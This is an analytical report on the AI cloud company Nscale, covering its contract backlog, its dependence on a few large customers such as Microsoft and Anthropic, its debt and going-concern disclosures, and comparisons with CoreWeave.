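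It is unclear whether the $103.4 billion total, dated 31 August, includes the Figure contract. The Next Web dates the contract's announcement to 3 September, but the companies could have signed earlier. By November the total had risen by $2.4 billion, less than the value of the Figure contract. If Nscale first counted that contract after August, other contracts must have lost value, perhaps because Microsoft left Loughton.

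### What the contract total measures

Nscale describes the contracts behind the total as "take-or-pay", EconoTimes reports. Such contracts require customers to pay for the capacity they reserve, even if they leave the chips idle. This makes the total firmer than an estimate based on expected use, but customers don't have to pay for capacity that Nscale fails to deliver.

Total contract value is Nscale's own measure. US accounting rules have a different one, remaining performance obligations, which is the revenue a company has yet to earn from contracts it has signed. The two can differ for several reasons:

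- Remaining performance obligations fall as the company provides the service. Total contract value, as Nscale describes it, covers the full term.
- The accounting measure generally leaves out years that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty.
- It includes uncertain payments, such as those that depend on how well the service runs, only if the company is unlikely to have to reverse them later.
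- Contracts that count as leases appear separately.

Suppose a customer signs a six-year contract for $6 billion. After two years of service, total contract value is still $6 billion, but remaining performance obligations are $4 billion. If the customer could leave without penalty after four years, remaining performance obligations would have been $4 billion at the start.

Nscale had $56.4 billion of remaining performance obligations on 30 June 2026, plus $2.0 billion of minimum lease payments, according to Cape Fear Advisors. This $58.4 billion total predates the Anthropic agreements. Two months later, Nscale's total contract value without Anthropic was $58.8 billion.

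This is fairly good evidence that Nscale did not inflate the rest of its total with optional extensions or years that customers can easily cancel. Anthropic's agreements are harder to judge, because the payments depend on Nscale's performance and Nscale may eventually record less than $44.6 billion in its accounts.

Investors can calculate Anthropic's and Microsoft's shares of Nscale's contracted revenue only because the prospectus describes their contracts individually. Companies report remaining performance obligations as a total for all customers, and the rule on large customers covers only a single year's revenue.

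### How the total grew in 2026

In early August, Nscale was reportedly telling investors that it had about $51 billion of contracts. By the end of the month, the total had risen by $52.4 billion. Anthropic accounts for $44.6 billion of the increase, and The Energy Mag attributes the remaining $7.8 billion to contracts with other AI developers.

However, most of that $7.8 billion was probably not new in August. Nscale's accounting measure, which would normally be lower than total contract value, was already $58.4 billion on 30 June. The $51 billion figure was therefore probably out of date or covered only some of the contracts.

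Dina reports that Nscale had $38.0 billion of contracts at the end of 2025. Microsoft's original chip orders, worth roughly $23 billion by press estimates, would have made up most of this.

| Customer | End of 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about $23 billion (estimate) | $43.8 billion |
| Anthropic | none | $44.6 billion |
| Everyone else | about $15 billion (estimate) | about $15.0 billion |
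| Total | $38.0 billion | $103.4 billion |

On these estimates, Microsoft and Anthropic account for all of the growth in contract value in 2026. The total value of other customers' contracts did not change, so their share fell from about 39% to 15%. New customers may have signed during the year, but their contracts would only have replaced others that ended.

The result depends on the price per chip. If the chips in Microsoft's first contracts cost $150,000 each instead of the estimated $120,000, those contracts were worth about $29 billion, and all other customers' contracts were worth about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Other customers would then have added about $6 billion in eight months, but Microsoft and Anthropic would still account for more than 90% of the growth.

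Anthropic's contract made Nscale less dependent on Microsoft, which accounted for about three-quarters of the contract value just before Anthropic signed. Nscale now has two very large customers instead of one, but Anthropic can leave if Nscale does not raise the money to serve it.

### How much is active

| Date | Active | Active and contracted | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $0.5 billion | $38.0 billion | 1.3% |
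| 31 August 2026 | $2.6 billion | $103.4 billion | 2.5% |
| November amendment | $6.4 billion | $105.8 billion | 6.0% |

Nscale has brought capacity online quickly from a very small base, and its active contracts grew almost thirteenfold in less than a year. The value of contracts it had signed but not begun to serve rose by more than $63 billion earlier in the year, because Nscale was signing contracts much faster than it opened sites. Between August and November, that value fell slightly, from $100.8 billion to $99.4 billion.

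The $6.4 billion in active contracts is still far larger than Nscale's revenue because it also covers several years. If these contracts run for the average term of 5.7 years, they would bring in about $1.1 billion a year, or $280 million a quarter. Nscale's third-quarter revenue was about $167 million, so revenue should rise further even if no more sites open.

The active share is a weak indicator of whether Nscale can serve Anthropic, its biggest customer. None of Anthropic's contract will count toward it until the first West Virginia capacity passes Anthropic's tests. Until then, the active share cannot exceed about 58%, even if Nscale delivers every other contract in full.

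### Why $18 billion a year is not a forecast

Nscale presented investors with an illustrative annual revenue of $18.1 billion, which is $103.4 billion divided by the average contract length of 5.7 years. This calculation treats all the contracts as if they ran over the same 5.7 years, but Microsoft's first site probably opened in early 2026, while Anthropic's should open at the end of 2027. Anthropic's contract would provide up to $7.4 billion a year, about 41% of the $18.1 billion, and Nscale can't earn any of it until that site opens.

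Some contracts could also end before others reach full service. Microsoft's earliest may finish in 2031. So even if Nscale built everything on time and customers paid the maximum, it would earn about $18 billion a year for at most a few years around the end of the decade.

Dividing total contract value by average contract length can give a misleading figure for annual revenue even when all the contracts start together. Suppose a company has one contract worth $90 billion over six years and another worth $10 billion over two. They bring in $15 billion and $5 billion a year, so the company earns $20 billion in each of the first two years and $15 billion in each of the next four. The simple average length is four years, which gives $25 billion a year, more than the company earns in any year. Weighting the average by contract value gives 5.6 years and $17.9 billion a year, which is closer but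 still doesn't match revenue in any year. Press reports do not specify which kind of average Nscale used.

Nscale's earlier projections are another reason for caution. The Information reported that documents Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's March fundraising projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. Nscale's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $307.5 million, so it would need almost $1.2 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the 2026 projection, about seven times its third-quarter revenue.

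The $30 billion projected for 2027 now looks unachievable, because it exceeds even what Nscale says it might earn once everything is built. The projection assumed Nscale would complete its purchase of the West Virginia site, which it did. It may also have assumed Microsoft would rent the site, as the two companies were planning at the time.

### Who has paid Nscale so far

#### The conflicting reports for 2025

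金融界 reports that Microsoft provided about 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. However, *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that nearly 75% came from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The two figures cannot both be right, because they add up to almost 150%.

Nscale's quarterly revenue points strongly to ByteDance. Revenue was $21.3 million in the first nine months of 2025 and $33.0 million for the full year, which leaves $11.7 million for the fourth quarter. Microsoft's deals with Nscale date from the autumn, and its first site was not due to open until early 2026. Even if Microsoft had provided all the fourth-quarter revenue, it would have accounted for only 35% of the year's total.

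The Financial Times reported that ByteDance was renting 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway. If ByteDance accounted for nearly 75% of Nscale's revenue, it would have paid about $24.5 million, or $10,600 per chip. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cover about five months' rent, which is plausible for a contract that began during the year.

Nscale does not name ByteDance in its filing. A company must disclose the share of revenue from any customer that accounts for at least 10% of the total, but it doesn't have to name the customer. The 73% and "nearly 75%" figures probably describe the same unnamed customer because they are so close, and 金融界 took that customer to be Microsoft.

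In April 2025, Nscale's plans depended on an expected $2 billion contract with ByteDance, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*. At $120,000 per chip, ByteDance's 2,304 chips would be worth less than $300 million over a full contract. It is not clear whether the larger deal failed or ByteDance has other, unreported capacity with Nscale.

#### The first half of 2026

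金融界 reports that Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 and that Nscale declined to identify it. No report has named the customer, which may not be the same as Nscale's largest customer in 2025.

| Revenue from | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest customer | about $24 million (73%) | about $73 million (52%) |
| Everyone else | about $9 million | about $67 million |

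The largest customer's share of revenue fell from 73% to 52% because Nscale's other customers paid more than seven times as much in six months as in the whole of 2025. The largest customer's payments also grew, but less quickly.

Nscale may still depend on a few customers, even though its largest customer's share of revenue fell. If the second-largest customer provided 40%, for example, two companies would account for 92% of revenue. Press reports give only the largest customer's share, although Nscale has to disclose any other customer that passed 10%.

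Revenue will probably become more concentrated again when the Texas site opens fully. If Microsoft paid the estimated $625 million a quarter there and the rest of Nscale's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Microsoft would account for at least 79% of revenue until other large contracts started. Anthropic's payments could reduce that share starting in 2028.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

Other neoclouds also rely on a few buyers. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's annual revenue, according to a March 2026 estimate that 李 cites. Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, a smaller share than Microsoft's at CoreWeave and about the same as Microsoft and Meta's combined share at Nebius.

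CoreWeave's order book is about the same size as Nscale's. The table uses CoreWeave's results for the first quarter of 2026, as reported by Claw Times, and the latest available figures for Nscale.

| Measure | Nscale | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Value of signed contracts | $105.8 billion (November 2026) | $99.4 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
| Quarterly revenue | about $167 million (third quarter of 2026) | $2.08 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
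| Contracts compared with a year of revenue at that rate | about 158 times | about 12 times |
| Share of contracted capacity running | about 5% of chips (September 2026) | more than 28% of power (first quarter of 2026) |
| Customers with at least $1 billion committed | three or four publicly known | ten |

The contract totals are not exactly comparable. CoreWeave's figure covers revenue it has yet to earn, so it is closer to Nscale's accounting measure than to total contract value. The mismatch makes almost no difference yet because Nscale has earned so little from its contracts, but it would grow as Nscale delivers more.

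Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the $103.4 billion was 3,133 times Nscale's 2025 revenue, compared with 9.9 times for Oracle, a much older company with large AI contracts. The firm adds that a high ratio is normal before a company has built the capacity and does not predict whether customers will pay. The ratio of 158 is more useful because it reflects the sites Nscale has opened since 2025.

CoreWeave is much closer than Nscale to earning its contract value. It expects to turn 36% of its backlog, about $36 billion, into revenue within two years and 75% within four. Nscale could not match those percentages even if it were already earning its illustrative $18.1 billion a year.

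CoreWeave also has more large customers, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue still rose from 62% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, even as CoreWeave signed large contracts with other companies, because those customers pay little until their capacity opens. Nscale could see the same delay with Anthropic, and it has fewer other customers to reduce Microsoft's share in the meantime.

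## The risks the filing attaches to a few large buyers

Nscale warns in its filing that it depends on a few customers for much of its revenue. This dependence is riskier for Nscale than for a company with little debt, because Nscale borrows to build each site and relies on the customer's payments to repay the loan. Nscale also discloses that its managers considered whether it might run out of money within a year.

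### What the concentration warning adds

Press reports quote only one sentence of the risk factor on customer concentration, in Chinese translation. In 金融界's version, a few customers account for a large part of revenue, while in 李's they account for most of it. The difference hardly matters because one customer provided more than half of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026.

The filing's warning about relying on a few large buyers is standard. Fortune (2025) reported that CoreWeave put a very similar one at the top of the risk factors in its own IPO filing. Microsoft and one other customer had together provided 77% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue, yet the company's market value roughly doubled in the year after it listed.

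CoreWeave could have coped better with losing a customer, though. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $324 million on revenue of $1.92 billion, but interest and other costs left it with a net loss of $863 million, or about 45 cents for every dollar of revenue. Nscale lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

A large buyer could harm Nscale in several ways, and the company's take-or-pay contracts protect it against only some of them. The table assumes that Nscale's contracts with its customers work as take-or-pay contracts usually do.

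| What the buyer does | Protection for Nscale | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | Good if the buyer changes its mind, poor if Nscale is late | Microsoft at Loughton |
| Delays | Good once the chips are ready for use | OpenAI's pause in Britain |
| Renegotiates | Good unless the buyer has a right to leave | None reported |
| Builds its own capacity | Good until the contract ends | None reported |
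| Cannot pay | Poor, since Nscale can only claim the debt | None reported, but Figure needs new funding |

Renegotiation may be the most likely of these for Anthropic. If Nscale missed its financing deadline, Anthropic could offer to stay in return for a 10% price cut. That would cost Nscale about $740 million a year, or two-thirds of the $1.1 billion it might have left after paying its lenders.

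Violeta Todorova, an analyst at the fund company Leverage Shares, points out that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. If Microsoft built enough data centres of its own, it would still have to pay Nscale for the capacity it has reserved, but it might have no reason to renew when its contracts end in the early 2030s.

Some of Nscale's other warnings are more informative because they describe its actual position. It discloses that nobody has committed the money to serve its largest customer, and that its managers had doubts about the next 12 months. Such disclosures are far less common among fast-growing companies than the warning that they will need more capital, which most of them give.

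### How much Nscale owes

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $78.9 million | Total debt |
| 30 June 2026 | $137.4 million | Total debt |
| 31 August 2026 | More than $8 billion | Liabilities, excluding Dell's financing |
| 30 September 2026 | $5.5 billion (preliminary) | Total debt |

The $8 billion figure comes from 金融界, and the others come from Dina. Liabilities can include unpaid bills, future rent and customers' advance payments as well as debt, so the fall from $8 billion to $5.5 billion does not mean that Nscale repaid anything.

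However, the Chinese word 金融界 uses can also mean debt. If it means debt here, the $8 billion probably includes loans that Nscale had arranged but not yet drawn. Nscale owed only $5.5 billion a month later, even though it had agreed to issue billions of dollars of convertible notes in between.

Those notes probably explain much of the third-quarter rise in debt. If Nscale had received the first $2.36 billion by the end of September, about $3 billion of new debt would have come from other sources.

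Most of that was probably loans for equipment. Nscale can borrow up to about $5.2 billion under its loans for Texas, North Carolina, Narvik and its other European sites. It signed the $1.4 billion European loan in February but had drawn very little of it by the end of June, when its total debt was $137.4 million.

At an assumed interest rate of 7%, $5.5 billion of debt would cost Nscale $385 million a year in interest, or 58% of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

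### How a lost customer becomes a loan default

Relying on a few large customers is riskier for a company with debt, because its loan payments stay the same when revenue falls. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $1 billion, running costs of $200 million and loan payments of $600 million. The first has 100 equal customers, so if it loses one, its revenue falls by $10 million and it can still pay its lenders. The second has two equal customers, so if it loses one, its revenue falls by $500 million and it is $300 million short of covering its running costs and loan payments.

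Nscale's Texas loan shows how this could work at a single site. Nscale set up a separate borrower there. Typically, such a borrower owns the chips and the right to the customer's payments, and it pledges both to the lenders. The customer pays into an account that the lenders control. The money covers running costs first and then loan payments, and the parent company gets what is left.

If Microsoft stopped paying, the borrower could use any cash reserve for a few months before defaulting. The lenders could then take over the chips and either sell them or find another customer. They would probably prefer a new customer, because moving the chips would be expensive and would interrupt the income.

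The lenders may have a large cushion. If complete GB300 systems cost $50,000 per chip, equipping the Texas site with 104,000 chips would cost about $5.2 billion, almost three times the $1.85 billion loan. The systems could lose half their value and still be worth $2.6 billion, more than the loan. But the cushion would be smaller if Dell has financed some of the same chips and has its own claim on them.

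A cushion for the lenders is a potential loss for Nscale's shareholders and noteholders, who come after them.

### Whether a default could spread

Using a separate borrower for each site should help contain a default. If the site in Madison, North Carolina, failed, its lenders would normally have no claim on the chips in Texas. This protection is weaker if the parent company, Nscale, has guaranteed the loans, because the lenders could then demand payment from it.

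Defaults can also spread through a cross-default clause, which makes a default on one loan count as a default on another. If the Texas loan had such a clause and the Madison borrower missed a $20 million payment, the Texas lenders could demand their whole $1.85 billion back, even if Microsoft had paid every bill on time. In practice, lenders often use this power to get a higher interest rate or more control, because demanding full repayment might bankrupt a site that is working well.

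No report says whether Nscale's loans have guarantees or cross-default clauses. The convertible notes are a likely place for a cross-default clause, because the parent company owes them and noteholders usually want to be able to act if a large subsidiary defaults.

The $1.4 billion European loan separates the risks less, because it pays for several groups of chips at sites in different countries. All the chips probably serve as collateral for the same loan, so a failure at one site could let the lenders claim the chips at the others.

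Microsoft is the main customer in Texas, Portugal and Narvik, so a dispute with it could affect several loans at once, even if they were completely separate legally. Microsoft is very unlikely to run out of money, but it could withhold payments at more than one site if Nscale's service had the same fault at each.

One site in Norway has already had cooling system leaks and a fire, Wheatley reports. The leaks could recur at other sites if they use the same cooling design, but the fire is more likely to be a local problem.

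### The going-concern assessment

US accounting rules require managers to assess whether their company can pay its debts as they fall due for a year after it issues its accounts. If that looks unlikely, there is "substantial doubt" about whether the company is a going concern, meaning a business that can keep operating. Managers then consider any plan they have to fix the problem, but they can rely on it only if they will probably carry it out and it will probably work.

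Nscale's spending plans relied on debt and share sales that nobody had committed to, so its managers considered whether there was substantial doubt about its ability to continue operating, according to 金融界. They concluded that Nscale could deal with the problem by delaying or reducing its investment in new sites.

The managers relied on cuts partly because they control their own spending, while the rules generally don't let them count money that outside investors might provide. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable evidence that Nscale could survive for a year without new funding, but not that it could also build everything its customers have ordered.

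No report says whether the managers changed this conclusion in November, when Nscale dropped its statement that it had enough money for 12 months. The conclusion could still hold if Nscale needs more money to keep building but can survive by building less.

#### What the cuts would do to the contracts

Anthropic's building would be the obvious place to cut spending, but delaying it could give Anthropic the right to end its contract. Nscale might therefore save cash over the next year but lose 43% of its contract value.

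Microsoft's orders for Rubin chips in Norway and Portugal, worth roughly $21 billion, would probably come next, because Nscale does not have to deliver them until 2027. Without those orders and Anthropic's business, Nscale would have about $37.8 billion of contracts, almost exactly what it had at the end of 2025.

Short delays would do less damage than long ones. If Nscale postponed the Rubin expansions by three months, Microsoft might accept a discount or compensation, particularly if it could not get the chips sooner elsewhere. A long delay would be harder to make up for because the chips would be closer to obsolete by the time Microsoft could use them.

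After cuts, Nscale would still owe rent in Texas and interest on its notes, and it might lose deposits on generators or other equipment. With fewer new sites, it would have less revenue to cover these costs from 2028 onwards.

### If Anthropic left

Without Anthropic, Nscale's order book at the end of August would have been $58.8 billion, about three-quarters of it from Microsoft. Its illustrative annual revenue would have been about $10.7 billion instead of $18.1 billion.

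The damage to Nscale would depend heavily on when Anthropic left. If Anthropic left before Nscale borrowed for the West Virginia campus, Nscale would lose no current revenue and would no longer need to raise the $30 billion. But it would lose what it had spent on the site and have much less to offer investors in an IPO. The Texas loan should be largely unaffected because Microsoft's payments support it.

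A later departure would be far worse for Nscale. If it had borrowed the full $30 billion at 7% over six years and Anthropic left two years after service began, Nscale would still owe about $21 billion. Its loan payments would be about $6.3 billion a year, or 85% of the most Anthropic would have paid annually.

A replacement customer would therefore have to pay nearly as much as Anthropic. If the market price of computing had fallen by more than 15%, Nscale could not cover its loan payments even with every chip rented out. It would need an even higher price to pay for fuel, staff and repairs as well. Newer chips usually push down the rent for older ones, so a 15% fall over two years is quite plausible.

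Losing Microsoft would cut the order book by almost the same amount, to $59.6 billion, but would hurt Nscale sooner because Microsoft's payments should help pay for much of the equipment that Nscale has already borrowed to buy. Losing Anthropic would limit Nscale's growth more, but would be less of a threat to its ability to pay its existing lenders.

### OpenAI's exit as a test

Nscale has already had to replace a well-known customer. In July 2025 it and Aker announced a Norwegian data centre with OpenAI as the main customer, Bloomberg reported. In September Nscale, OpenAI and Nvidia announced Stargate UK, a project named after OpenAI's wider data centre programme.

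OpenAI dropped out of both projects in April 2026. Todorova describes the British project as paused and says OpenAI cited high energy costs and uncertainty about regulation there. 金融界 and 李 say OpenAI withdrew from both countries.

Microsoft took over the Norwegian project. Its order for Rubin chips at Narvik dates from the same month, so it is probably for the capacity that OpenAI gave up. At the estimated price per chip, the order would be worth about $6.5 billion, but neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published the price. Google planned to replace OpenAI in Britain, but Nscale has not announced a signed contract with Google.

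Microsoft has since turned down or left Nscale projects too, which gives a few more cases to compare.

| Project | Who left or passed | Who came next | How firm the replacement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | OpenAI | Microsoft | Signed |
| Stargate UK | OpenAI | Google | Planned |
| Monarch, West Virginia | Microsoft | Anthropic | Signed for about a third of the capacity, subject to financing |
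| Ward County, second phase | Microsoft | Probably Figure | Signed for part of the capacity |
| Loughton, England | Microsoft | Nobody | No grid power until the 2030s |

These cases suggest that Nscale can find new customers when it has power or can credibly promise it. In Norway, it replaced OpenAI with a richer company, and it found a customer for the first Monarch building within months of Microsoft dropping out. Loughton, where Nscale could not get power, is the only project without a likely replacement customer.

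Nscale's new customers reduced some risks and increased others. Microsoft was a stronger customer than OpenAI, but taking its order made Nscale more dependent on Microsoft. Adding Anthropic and Figure reduced that dependence but increased the risk that a customer could not pay, because both have weaker finances than Microsoft.

Todorova argues that the British pause shows that contracted demand is not always guaranteed. But there are no reports that OpenAI had signed a binding contract, so its exit is better evidence that Nscale's announced plans can fall through than that its take-or-pay contracts can.

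It is also weak evidence that Nscale could replace Anthropic. Few companies could take over a contract worth $44.6 billion, and both Microsoft and Google had already passed on the same campus. If demand for computing fell, Anthropic might leave just as other companies were cutting back.

### Why a few buyers might be enough

Having a few strong customers can be safer than having many weak ones. Many AI start-ups might fail together if investors stopped funding AI, while Microsoft can pay Nscale from the profits of its other businesses even if its AI services disappoint.

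The contracts also last 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag, long enough for Nscale to repay most of its chip loans before it has to find new customers. A neocloud that rented out chips by the hour could lose half its revenue in a bad month, even with hundreds of customers.

Investment-grade ratings on the Texas and North Carolina loans give this view some outside support. A rating agency would have looked at the contracts, which the public has seen only in part, and judged that the lenders would probably get their money back. But the ratings cover only these two secured loans, worth up to $3.05 billion in total, and not Nscale's unsecured notes, its shares or the West Virginia campus, which needs almost ten times as much money.

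Demand for computing also still seems strong, as Anthropic's interest in a second building suggests. While capacity is scarce, a customer that leaves Nscale may have to wait for another supplier, and another customer may want the capacity it gives up. This scarcity protects Nscale most at sites that already have power and chips, but Nscale has few such sites.

### Analysts' doubts and the fall in AI shares

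The investment bank Rothschild & Co Redburn recommended selling shares in Nscale's listed competitors. It was more worried about their high lease costs and dependence on debt than about them losing particular customers. The bank was not rating Nscale, but the same concerns apply to it.

The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* is more directly critical, calling Nscale a "puny" newcomer to the neocloud business despite its rapid growth and large order book. In March, The Information had reported that American Intelligence & Power, the company selling the Monarch site, was only seven weeks old. Investors therefore had no record of it building anything under that name, though the site itself could still be good.

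These doubts are well founded, because most of Nscale's order book depends on sites it has not finished. They are a weaker argument against its customers, because Nscale is responsible for finishing the data centres, and Microsoft's contracts look sound if Nscale can deliver.

Investors became more cautious about the whole industry in autumn 2026. 金融界 reported that CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 10% in the month before 21 September, while those of Nebius were roughly flat. Both companies' shares fell sharply later. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay of Nscale's IPO partly to this loss of confidence and partly to construction problems in Britain and Norway.

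Share prices may have fallen because investors decided they had been paying too much for the same contracts, not because customers want less computing. But a low valuation could itself cause Nscale to lose a customer, because Anthropic can leave if Nscale does not raise enough money in time.

A low valuation would also mean existing shareholders give up much more of the company to raise that money. If lenders wanted Nscale to put $6 billion of its own money into the West Virginia campus, it could raise that by selling new shares. At a valuation of $35 billion before the sale, the new investors would get about 15% of the company. At $17.5 billion, in the middle of the range investors have suggested, they would get about 26%.
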